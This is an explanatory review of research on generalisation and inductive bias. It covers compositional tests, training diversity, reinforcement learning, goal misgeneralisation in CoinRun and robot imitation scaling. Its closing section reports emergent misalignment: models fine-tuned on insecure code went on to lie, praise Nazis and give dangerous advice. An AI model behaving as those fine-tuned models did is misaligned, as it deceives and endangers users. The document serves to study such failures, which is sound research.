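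The result also appears to conflict with *LLMs on the Line*, which found that changing the architecture had little effect on how language models transfer from one body of text to another. The two may be compatible, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over many kinds of text. Sigmoid heads, for example, improved predictions for scientific papers and worsened them for tweets.

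## New combinations of familiar parts

Researchers have studied compositional generalisation, or success on new combinations of familiar parts, for much longer in language than in images. A widely used test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. In SCAN, a network translates commands into sequences of actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In the "add jump" version, the training data contain many commands with other verbs, but "jump" appears only on its own. The test set contains commands such as "jump twice".

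*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes networks that learned "run" and "run twice" from the training data but could not handle "jump twice". The intended answer is JUMP JUMP, but a rule in which "twice" repeats every verb except "jump" fits the training data just as well. According to *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), recurrent networks did very well when Lake and Baroni split the commands randomly between training and test, but failed when the test required a general rule for combining words.

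Transformers trained in the usual way have the same weakness. Lake and Baroni (2023) report in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that one such model made no errors on new SCAN commands from the training distribution but got 99.27% of the "add jump" commands wrong.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts and rules reliably. A symbolic system can store the rule "x twice → x x", where x stands for any verb, and apply it to "jump" as soon as "jump" is labelled as a verb. Many researchers concluded that networks need compositional structure built into their architecture.

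### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni used an ordinary transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, but trained it differently, with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. The method uses 100,000 training episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the transformer receives up to 14 example instructions with their answers, followed by a new instruction to translate. Word meanings change between episodes, so memorising them does not help. The transformer has to infer them from the examples and combine them, which is a form of in-context learning.

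In the main test, each answer is a row of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. "Wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, because "blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it. "Kiki" swaps the outputs of the phrases before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue, green, red, green. Lake and Baroni excluded this grammar from the training episodes, and also excluded versions of it with different words or colours.

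They gave the same 14 examples and 10 new instructions to 25 people.

| | People | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The transformer's figures come from the most systematic training run, with answers sampled according to the probabilities it gave them. When Lake and Baroni always took its most probable answer, it got everything right. Its similarity to people is less impressive than it looks, because they had added human-like mistakes to the training answers at roughly the rates they had observed in people.

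The training answers in SCAN followed exact rules, so the improvement on it does not depend on imitating people. The table gives error rates, including some for COGS, which tests whether networks can translate English sentences into logical formulas.

| Test | Usual training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "add jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
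| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that meta-learning had a similar benefit for combinations of colours and animals that were missing from the study examples.

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni created the training episodes by swapping the meanings of words. This gave the transformer practice in treating one verb like another, which is what "add jump" requires. But the transformer still got every answer wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than those in training, and when COGS used three kinds of new sentence structure.

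Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the instruction is unlike the examples in that episode. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, go further and argue that the network has simply learned the distribution of tasks, which requires no compositionality. They did not test this on Lake and Baroni's transformer. They are right that success depends on the range of training episodes, but the transformer also had to combine words correctly under a grammar it had never encountered. The results therefore count against the claim that a network needs built-in symbolic structure, though they do not show that ordinary training would produce the same ability.

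### Starting weights learned from other tasks

Training on related tasks can also give quite different architectures similar inductive biases. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues trained 430 models of four kinds: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs. They used many earlier tasks to learn starting weights and step sizes that minimise the average loss on further examples from a task after one step of gradient descent on a few examples. A network then starts a new task from these weights, instead of random ones, and takes a single such step.

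In one test, a network had to distinguish 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. Guessing among the 20 would score 5%. The table compares 200 training steps from random starting weights with a single step from learned starting weights.

| Architecture | Random start | Learned start, all alphabets | Learned start, ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
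| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Learned starting weights reduced the gap between the convolutional network and the transformer from 62 points to 5. The LSTM still did badly. In an easier test, the networks learned rules such as "red and square" from five labelled images. The four architectures scored between 63.5% and 71.7% when they started from random weights, and between 82.3% and 85.8% when they started from learned ones.

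Architecture mattered more when the new tasks were less like the earlier ones. When the starting weights came only from ancient alphabets, the convolutional network lost 5 points and the transformer lost 34. Bencomo and colleagues also tested modular arithmetic, in which a network learns the remainders after division by a number called the modulus. Networks whose starting weights came from odd moduli did moderately well on even ones in the same range. But when the earlier tasks used moduli from 1 to 20 and the new ones used 21 to 40, every architecture failed badly.

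Like pretrained weights, the learned starting weights count as inductive bias on a new task but come from the data of earlier tasks. The architecture still affected how far the resulting ability extended.

### Breaking the link between colour and shape

More varied data can also improve composition without meta-learning. Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, trained a transformer to fill in missing words in text descriptions of images, such as "small red rubber [?]". The images were computer-generated scenes containing three to ten objects. The objects were spheres, which appeared in every colour during training, and cubes and cylinders, which each lacked some colours. The researchers then tested the transformer on the missing combinations.

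With eight colours, the transformer named shapes almost perfectly in distribution, but its accuracy fell by 99 percentage points on the new combinations. Guessing would have scored 33%, so the transformer was evidently using an object's colour to predict its shape. Training on more images with the same eight colours slightly worsened its performance on new combinations.

Del Río and colleagues then changed the images in three ways. They increased the number of colours (diversity), limited each image to three colours (burstiness), or randomly shifted all the hues in an image (latent intervention).

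| Change to the training images | Largest gain in shape accuracy on new combinations | Effect on naming colours |
|---|---|---|
| 216 colours instead of 8 | 89 points | about 6 points worse in distribution, but better on new combinations |
| At most three colours per image | 14.8 points | up to 14.3 points worse on new combinations |
| Random shifts in hue | 15 points | accuracy on new combinations maintained |

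A transformer trained on 216 colours did far better on new combinations than one trained on eight colours, even with a quarter as many images, so the number of images cannot explain the improvement.

Part of the explanation is how much an object's colour reveals about its shape. The mutual information between colour C and shape S measures this:

I(C; S) = Σ p(c, s) log₂ [p(c, s) / (p(c)p(s))],

where p(c, s) is the proportion of objects with colour c and shape s. Suppose that half the objects are cubes and half are cylinders. If the two shapes have no colours in common, knowing the colour settles the shape, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If half the objects have colours that both shapes share equally, it falls to 0.5 bits, because colour settles the shape for only the other half. At zero, colour is no help in predicting shape.

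A transformer can reduce its training loss by inferring shape from colour when the two have high mutual information. When mutual information is low, it has to use the shape itself, which still works if the colour changes. Del Río and colleagues varied the proportion of shared colours while keeping the total number of colours fixed. Across their datasets, mutual information (adjusted for how varied the two attributes were) had a correlation of −0.79 with accuracy on new combinations.

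Having more colours still helped when mutual information was about the same, so mutual information is not the whole explanation. Making the eight-colour transformer smaller lowered its accuracy on new combinations, and making the 216-colour one larger raised it. More colours therefore do not seem to have helped by exhausting the transformer's capacity to memorise combinations, which was an explanation the researchers considered. More colours may have made the test easier. The 216 colours divide the same colour range more finely, so a cube in an unseen colour may look much like a cube in the training data.

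Del Río and colleagues also examined how the trained transformers represented the objects. In those that generalised well, changing a cube into a cylinder tended to shift the internal representation in the same direction whatever the object's colour. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, explain why this helps. If a network represents each image as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, then

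blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

The network can therefore represent a blue circle correctly without having seen one. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with this additive structure, two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough for the network to generalise perfectly to all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

The theorem assumes the additive structure, but the networks in their experiments developed it only when the training data were highly diverse. Adding attribute values and combinations helped, but adding images of the same combinations did not. A vision transformer did no better than the convolutional network they mainly used. They chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations, so their scores are biased upward. The pretrained models CLIP and DINO did better than chance on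 similar tests but were far from perfect. Large datasets don't necessarily provide the diversity needed, since many plausible word pairs, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent in LAION-400M.

### How many combinations training must cover

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts in each, so training on all of them soon becomes impossible. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied how many a network needs to train on. They built each task from a few modules chosen from a larger set. Each module is a matrix of weights, and the chosen matrices are added together to form a small network. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from sixteen, and giving the modules different strengths adds further variation. A separate, fully connected network received an input and a description of the task, and had to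 predict the small network's output.

Training on more tasks improved the network's predictions on combinations left out of training. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With enough training tasks, larger networks did better on new combinations, even though they had more capacity to memorise the training combinations. In the regression experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, wider transformers memorised more.

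Redhardt and colleagues suggest that their networks generalised because they preferred simple solutions. Memorising every task takes a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of parts in each combination. They prove that a network can instead approximate all the tasks to within an error ε with a number of neurons of order

1/√ε + M,

where M is the number of modules. This shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. The evidence for that comes from their experiments.

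The training tasks also have to include the right combinations of modules. If a module never appears in training, the network cannot learn it. Training can also fail, less obviously, when every module appears but the modules form separate groups. If modules 1 to 8 only ever appear with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, the training data do not show how the two groups combine. Adding more tasks within each group would not fix this.

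The form of the task description mattered less. The network generalised when the description listed the modules directly, gave them in words or showed only examples of the task, though some descriptions required a larger network. When the description was a set of examples, a linear formula could recover the modules quite accurately from activity inside the network, but not from the input.

### A rule inside the network

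Researchers can also look inside a network for a general rule that works for any token. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, models had to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. If the example is "cup hat hat" (ABB), then "pen box" should continue with "box", but if the example is "cup hat cup" (ABA), it should continue with "pen".

When each token always filled the same role, A or B, a model could identify the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. This shortcut explains why models with a vocabulary of 100, unlike models with larger vocabularies, failed when the test reversed the roles.

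The researchers found attention heads in the first layer that linked the third token to the earlier token it matched. The output of these heads was similar for examples of the same pattern, even when the tokens differed. To test whether this information about the pattern affected the answer, the researchers calculated the average internal activity at the third token for each pattern. In each prompt, they then subtracted the average for its pattern from the activity at that token and added the average for the other pattern, without changing any tokens. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the model then gave the other pattern's answer.

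The table shows flip rates at the point when each model first reached 95% accuracy in distribution.

| Tokens in the vocabulary | Patterns in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

All the training sets in the table had two million prompts, so the amount of data does not explain the differences. But the ten patterns in the third row were five tokens long instead of three, so that row does not isolate the effect of the number of patterns. In a separate experiment, the flip rate was 98% when tokens could fill either role and nearly zero when every token had a fixed role, although in-distribution accuracy was close to perfect in both cases.

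The researchers then removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for working with symbols. Flip rates stayed at 100% in two of the altered designs and averaged about 90% in a third. Even a fully connected network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 steps to learn the task and the transformer took 20,000. The researchers conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of these symbolic mechanisms.

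Their own comparison of model sizes qualifies this conclusion. With a vocabulary of 50, the standard 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, while a two-layer one with about half a million weights had a flip rate of 96%. Both were trained on the same data, so their size determined which method they learned first. The larger transformer developed the general mechanism only after training for about 6.5 times as long. Using a smaller network therefore helped here, although it hurt in del Río's experiments.

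### A built-in bias that suits only one task

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis studied tasks on which ordinary networks failed and a suitable architecture succeeded. They based the tasks on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles in which a solver has to infer how one grid of coloured squares becomes another. Each image contained a single object, and the network had to produce a new image with the object moved or rotated. Each set of tasks had two shapes, two colours and two actions, making eight combinations. The networks trained on four. Of the other four, three differed from the nearest training combination in one property, and the last differed in two.

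When the task was to move the object, a transformer produced a completely correct image for about 40% of the tests with one changed property. A convolutional network and a fully connected one did so for no more than 10%. With two changed properties, none of the three produced a single correct image. The researchers also designed a network that copied pixels from the input to the output and was biased towards moving whole rows and columns together. It scored 100% on both kinds of test.

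When the task was to rotate the object, this network failed on the combination with two changed properties, as did all the others. Its last layer shows where each output pixel came from, so the researchers could see that it moved rows and columns of pixels. It had not learned to treat the object as a unit to which it could apply different actions. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis therefore argue that a high score on an OOD test is not enough to show that a network has learned compositional features.

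Copying rows and columns moves an object correctly, so the features were wrong only in that they did not suit other actions. The test on moved objects could not have revealed this limit, even though every combination in it was new. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of more diverse data, because each property had only two values throughout. Del Río's transformer failed almost completely with eight colours and succeeded with 216, but the ARC-like experiments included no comparable increase in the number of shapes, colours or actions.

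## Game-playing agents and robots trained in varied environments

With games and robots, researchers can decide exactly how many levels or rooms a system trains in. Most of the game experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a network, called an agent, chooses actions in an environment and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

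### New levels of the same game

Many researchers used to train and test agents on the same game levels, so a high score could come from memorised moves. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for measuring how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the left end of a level, must get past obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin at the right end. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

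Some agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so agents with more levels had more varied experience but the same amount of it. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by a small convolutional network and a larger one, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
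|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 84.0% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

These results allow a direct comparison of the two explanations. With 500 training levels, the larger network completed about 10 percentage points more of the new levels than the small one. The small network needed between 4,000 and 8,000 levels to match that result, so changing the network helped about as much as increasing the number of levels roughly tenfold. With only 100 levels, however, the larger network had no advantage. With 4,000 or more, the small network also failed on about a tenth of its training levels, so its lower scores at those sizes partly reflect difficulty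 in learning the game at all.

Cobbe and colleagues then kept the number of levels at 500 and tried several kinds of regularisation. Weight decay helped, as did data augmentation, which covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped less than weight decay. Combining weight decay, data augmentation and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network) worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, so they may all correct much the same problem. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these methods, but those runs were twice as long as the weight decay runs.

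*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. Wider networks again generalised better when trained on 500 levels. In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and became good at the first several. Randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

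The new levels in these tests came from the same generator as the training levels, so success on them is in-distribution generalisation. In CoinRun, the coin was also at the right end of every training and test level.

### The coin that never moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

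The 100,000 levels did not prevent this because the coin was always at the end, so "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. The layouts and obstacles varied, so the agent could not rely on memorised sequences of moves, but another million levels with the coin at the end would have provided no evidence against running to the right. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure requires varied levels, since an agent trained on too few would get stuck in a new level instead of running skilfully past the coin. In Qin's grammar experiments, varied sentences similarly made models apply the wrong rule more consistently.

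Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of them, greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had always seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this calculation predicted, so the coin had some influence on them.

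The 2% figure does not apply to every game. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though by then the cheese was often not in the corner.

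In another version of the maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so their inductive bias favoured colour over shape.

The CoinRun agents also show that two parts of one agent can learn different goals from the same levels. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward beside the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let agents pass through that wall, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases, away from the place the critic rated highest.

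### Choosing levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose that the reward for a level lies between 0 and 1, and that the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that follows the wrong goal loses reward only in those levels, so its average loss is at most α. If training gets within ε of the best possible average and

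α ≤ ε,

then it may end with an agent that follows the wrong goal. For example, if the coin moves in 1% of levels, ignoring it costs at most 0.01 on average. If the coin moves in every level after training and each miss costs more than 0.5, the same agent then loses more than half of the available reward.

This result shows only that the failure is possible. Langosco's agents mostly avoided it with α at 2%, and the theorem does not model the inductive bias that would determine which of the nearly optimal agents training finds. But the theorem does explain why the number of levels is a poor measure of diversity. If 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, the average penalty for ignoring the coin is the same with a thousand levels as with a million.

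Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend choosing training levels by regret, the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. A second program searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the coin has the highest regret on levels where the coin has moved, so it will train on many more of them. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

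In their experiments with simple mazes, training on randomly chosen levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust but still failed in some cases. These methods require a generator that can produce levels where the goals differ, and a reward that is correct in those levels. They would not have helped Langosco's agents if the level generator had been unable to place the coin elsewhere.

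An agent's earlier training also affects which goal it learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze. They then trained copies of these agents to find a second object. This gave them 108 agents, which they tested in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs.

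The agents had never faced a choice between objects in training, but their choices were consistent. For about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, the opposite of Langosco's result with the yellow gem. Both studies used convolutional networks, so such networks do not seem to have a fixed preference for shape or colour. The particular features also mattered in Brown and Young's mazes, where a cross shape had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest.

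Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. For example, if both target objects were red, the agent's preference for red grew stronger and it learned less about the second object's shape. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. In effect, training on the first task changed the agent's inductive bias for the second.

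### Robots in new rooms

Many robots learn by imitation, with a network trained to reproduce the movements in human demonstrations. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. One task was to pour from a bottle into a mug and then put the bottle on a coaster, and another was to place a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

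For their main comparison, they collected up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with different objects in each. They tested the robot in eight new places with new objects, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores for a total of about 450 demonstrations.

| Training places | Demonstrations per place | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
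| 8 | about 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over eight times as many places more than doubled the score for the mouse task. With 32 places, collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised the scores only to 0.88 for pouring and 0.92 for the mouse. Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per place (400 for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). Using several sets of objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16.

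Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall (1 minus the score) followed a power law in n, the number of objects or places. Least-squares fits to their scores give the following formulas for the shortfall.

| What varied in training | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one place | 0.83 n^−0.70 | 0.83 n^−0.70 |
| Places, with the same objects | 1.18 n^−0.84 | 0.83 n^−0.47 |
| Places and objects together | 1.07 n^−0.58 | 1.26 n^−0.68 |

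According to the last formula for the mouse task, doubling the number of places removes about 38% of the remaining shortfall. The researchers predicted from their fit that a score of 0.99 on this task would take 1,191 places. That is 37 times the largest number they tested, and each fit has only six data points. The formula also gives a shortfall of 1.26 for a single place, although the largest possible shortfall is 1. It summarises the results fairly well from a few places to 32, but it is weak evidence about the results with a thousand.

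Robots trained on data from 32 places succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in new places, on the two original tasks and two additional ones. Four people collected the demonstrations for the additional tasks in one afternoon.

The researchers' own tests of the network contradict their summary phrase, "diversity is all you need". The part of the network that processes camera images was pretrained on a large image collection. When they replaced its weights with random ones and used the same demonstrations from 32 places, the score for pouring fell from 0.90 to 0.03. A smaller pretrained version scored 0.66. That loss of 0.24 is about as large as the gain from increasing the number of places from 8 to 32, although the two comparisons come from different test sessions. Enlarging the part of the network that generates movements did not help.

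### Larger robot models

More recent experiments have used robot models that follow written instructions and handle many tasks. *π0.5* (2025) tested one such model by varying the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct data samples the same. Performance in new locations rose steadily, and with 104 training locations it was about as good as that of a model trained with data from the test homes. But the result also depended on other data in the training mixture. Models trained without that other data did much worse, even if they had seen data from the test homes.

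*EgoVerse* (2026) describes a similar experiment with recordings of people doing tasks by hand. With four hours of recordings in total, increasing the number of scenes from four to eight improved predictions for new scenes. This is weaker evidence about robots because the experiment measured the model's predictions rather than whether a robot completed the task. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes a broader test with a fixed number of samples, which would include new tasks and new combinations of task and place.

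Simulations allow far more environments. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compared pretraining in 5, 25 and 2,500 simulated kitchens. After further training on the target tasks, success rose from 53.3% with 5 kitchens to 62.4% with 2,500, a modest gain. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), success under changed camera angles rose from 27% with 100 environments to 43% with 10,000.

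More varied data can also make a robot perform worse. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that OpenVLA, an earlier robot model, improved when its developers removed DROID, a large dataset recorded in many different places, from its training data. The same paper found, however, that the number of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task.

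The size of the pretrained model matters most when demonstrations are scarce. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), increasing the size from 2 billion to 552 billion weights raised success on one set of tasks from 39.4% to 77.4% with five demonstrations per task. The advantage generally shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. In CoinRun, by contrast, the larger network had no advantage with the fewest levels, and its advantage grew at first as levels were added. Pretraining may explain the difference, because it gave the robot models useful knowledge before the first demonstration, whereas the CoinRun agents started from random weights.

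A robot model with broad pretraining can still fail in new surroundings after narrow training on a task. In *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026), after training on real demonstrations with little variety, the π0.5 model succeeded in only 16.4% of trials in new surroundings, and a model called DP succeeded in 7.1%. The researchers then used an image generator to change the backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting in the starting images, and generated new training examples from the results. Both models did much better in new surroundings after training on these examples, which required no new human demonstrations.

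## Why narrow fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour broadly

Large language models can have the opposite problem to narrowly trained robots, because fine-tuning on narrow data sometimes changes their behaviour in situations far outside that data. Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 (with a journal version in Nature in 2026) and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant always answered programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave some hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

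The fine-tuning examples were all of one kind, so their diversity cannot explain such broad generalisation. They fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and also a broad one, "behave badly whatever the request". A preference for the broad rule must come from the learner, but the learner here includes weights already shaped by pretraining on a vast range of text.

### Controls and rates

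Code is insecure if, for example, it copies a visitor's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker read or delete other people's records. In the training data, the user never asks for insecure code and the assistant never warns about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One has the same requests with secure answers. The other keeps the insecure answers, but the users ask for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course.

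Neither control dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests. The secure one shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. The educational one is more informative. The model learned to write exactly the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but it generalised differently because of the reason users gave for requesting the code.

The headline rate of about 20% misaligned answers for GPT-4o came from eight questions that Betley's group had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the group had fixed in advance.

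Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished this sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described shooting the person after training on insecure code. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower each model scored after insecure code than after secure code, for the five open models with a statistically significant difference on at least one random seed.

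| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

GPT-4o scored 2.38 points lower. Across all 13 models, the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of weights, though GPT-4o's size is an estimate from outside OpenAI. Size does not fully explain the effect, because the average effect was about twice as big in DeepSeek-V3.1 as in its base version, which is equally large but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

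Betley's group also found that, for the same number of training steps, models trained on fewer distinct examples of insecure code became less misaligned. Diversity within a narrow dataset therefore seems to encourage broad generalisation, much as more varied syntax trees led Qin's models to settle on a general grammar rule, whether or not it was the right one.

### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

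Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's inductive bias. They compared two versions of a model, one trained to misbehave generally and the other to misbehave only on the subject of the fine-tuning data, such as medicine. To get the narrow version, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

One analysis compared the training loss that the general and narrow solutions reached when their weight changes had the same norm, or overall size. Size matters because gradient descent often ends near its starting point, here the pretrained weights. For example, a weight change of a given size might lower the loss by 0.8 if it makes the model misbehave generally, but by 0.5 if it affects only medical answers. Gradient descent would then tend towards the general solution, even though the narrow one would also fit the data.

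Soligo and colleagues also compared the solutions' stability, meaning how little the loss rises when they perturb a solution. A more stable solution has a wider region of low loss around it, so according to the volume hypothesis, training is more likely to find it. The general solution did better on both measures, and they concluded that emergent misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment.

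In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this conclusion. They changed the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to see whether training could reach a different solution. They found no strong runs in which the model fitted the training data equally well and behaved better on other subjects.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to conflict with this, because most of their models learned the narrow task first. They saved each model every few steps and looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. By that checkpoint, the models in the seven runs with emergent misalignment had acquired 93% of the coding behaviour on average. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached that level after 8 of its 40 steps. Both findings could hold if the broad solution helps mainly late in training,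 when the loss is already low. Zhang's group compared only runs with similar or lower loss, whereas a model that stops training early probably has a slightly higher loss.

The size of the training steps also affected the outcome. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o with a learning rate of 3% of the default, it kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, but the gap in alignment shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. The data and starting weights were the same, so the change came from the optimiser's settings. The experiment doesn't show whether small steps lead to a different kind of solution or leave the model at an earlier stage of the same path.

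Early stopping worked less well for models that learned to give reckless medical advice. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned on the sentence test, on average after 39% of the training progress, and stopping before that point never preserved 90% of the task performance. However, the test includes sentences about harm and safety, so for these models it was much closer to the training data.

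### A preference learned in pretraining

The measurements of loss and stability help explain why training favours the broad solution, but not why that solution is more efficient. One possible reason is that pretraining text associates certain acts with certain characters. In fiction, news and online discussions, a person who secretly sabotages a colleague's work is likely to be dishonest in other ways. A model has to learn these associations to predict such text. Fine-tuning it to sabotage code may then make it more likely to show the character's other traits, because this takes only a small change to an existing representation. In that case, the inductive bias would itself be learned, as in Bencomo's experiments.

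Several groups have looked for such a character inside the network. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cite work that found "misaligned persona" features that researchers could strengthen or weaken to change the model's behaviour. They argue, however, that the fine-tuned model's misbehaviour fades as prompts become less like the training data, and that the model does not turn into a generally evil character.

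They tested this with 822 prompts from real chatbot users, all of which a model could answer in a harmful way. For each prompt they recorded the activity inside the model before fine-tuning, as a list of numbers a. They then calculated

distance = 1 − cos(a, μ),

where μ is the average activity for the fine-tuning examples and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and score was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts, but the pattern appeared in all 12 cases.

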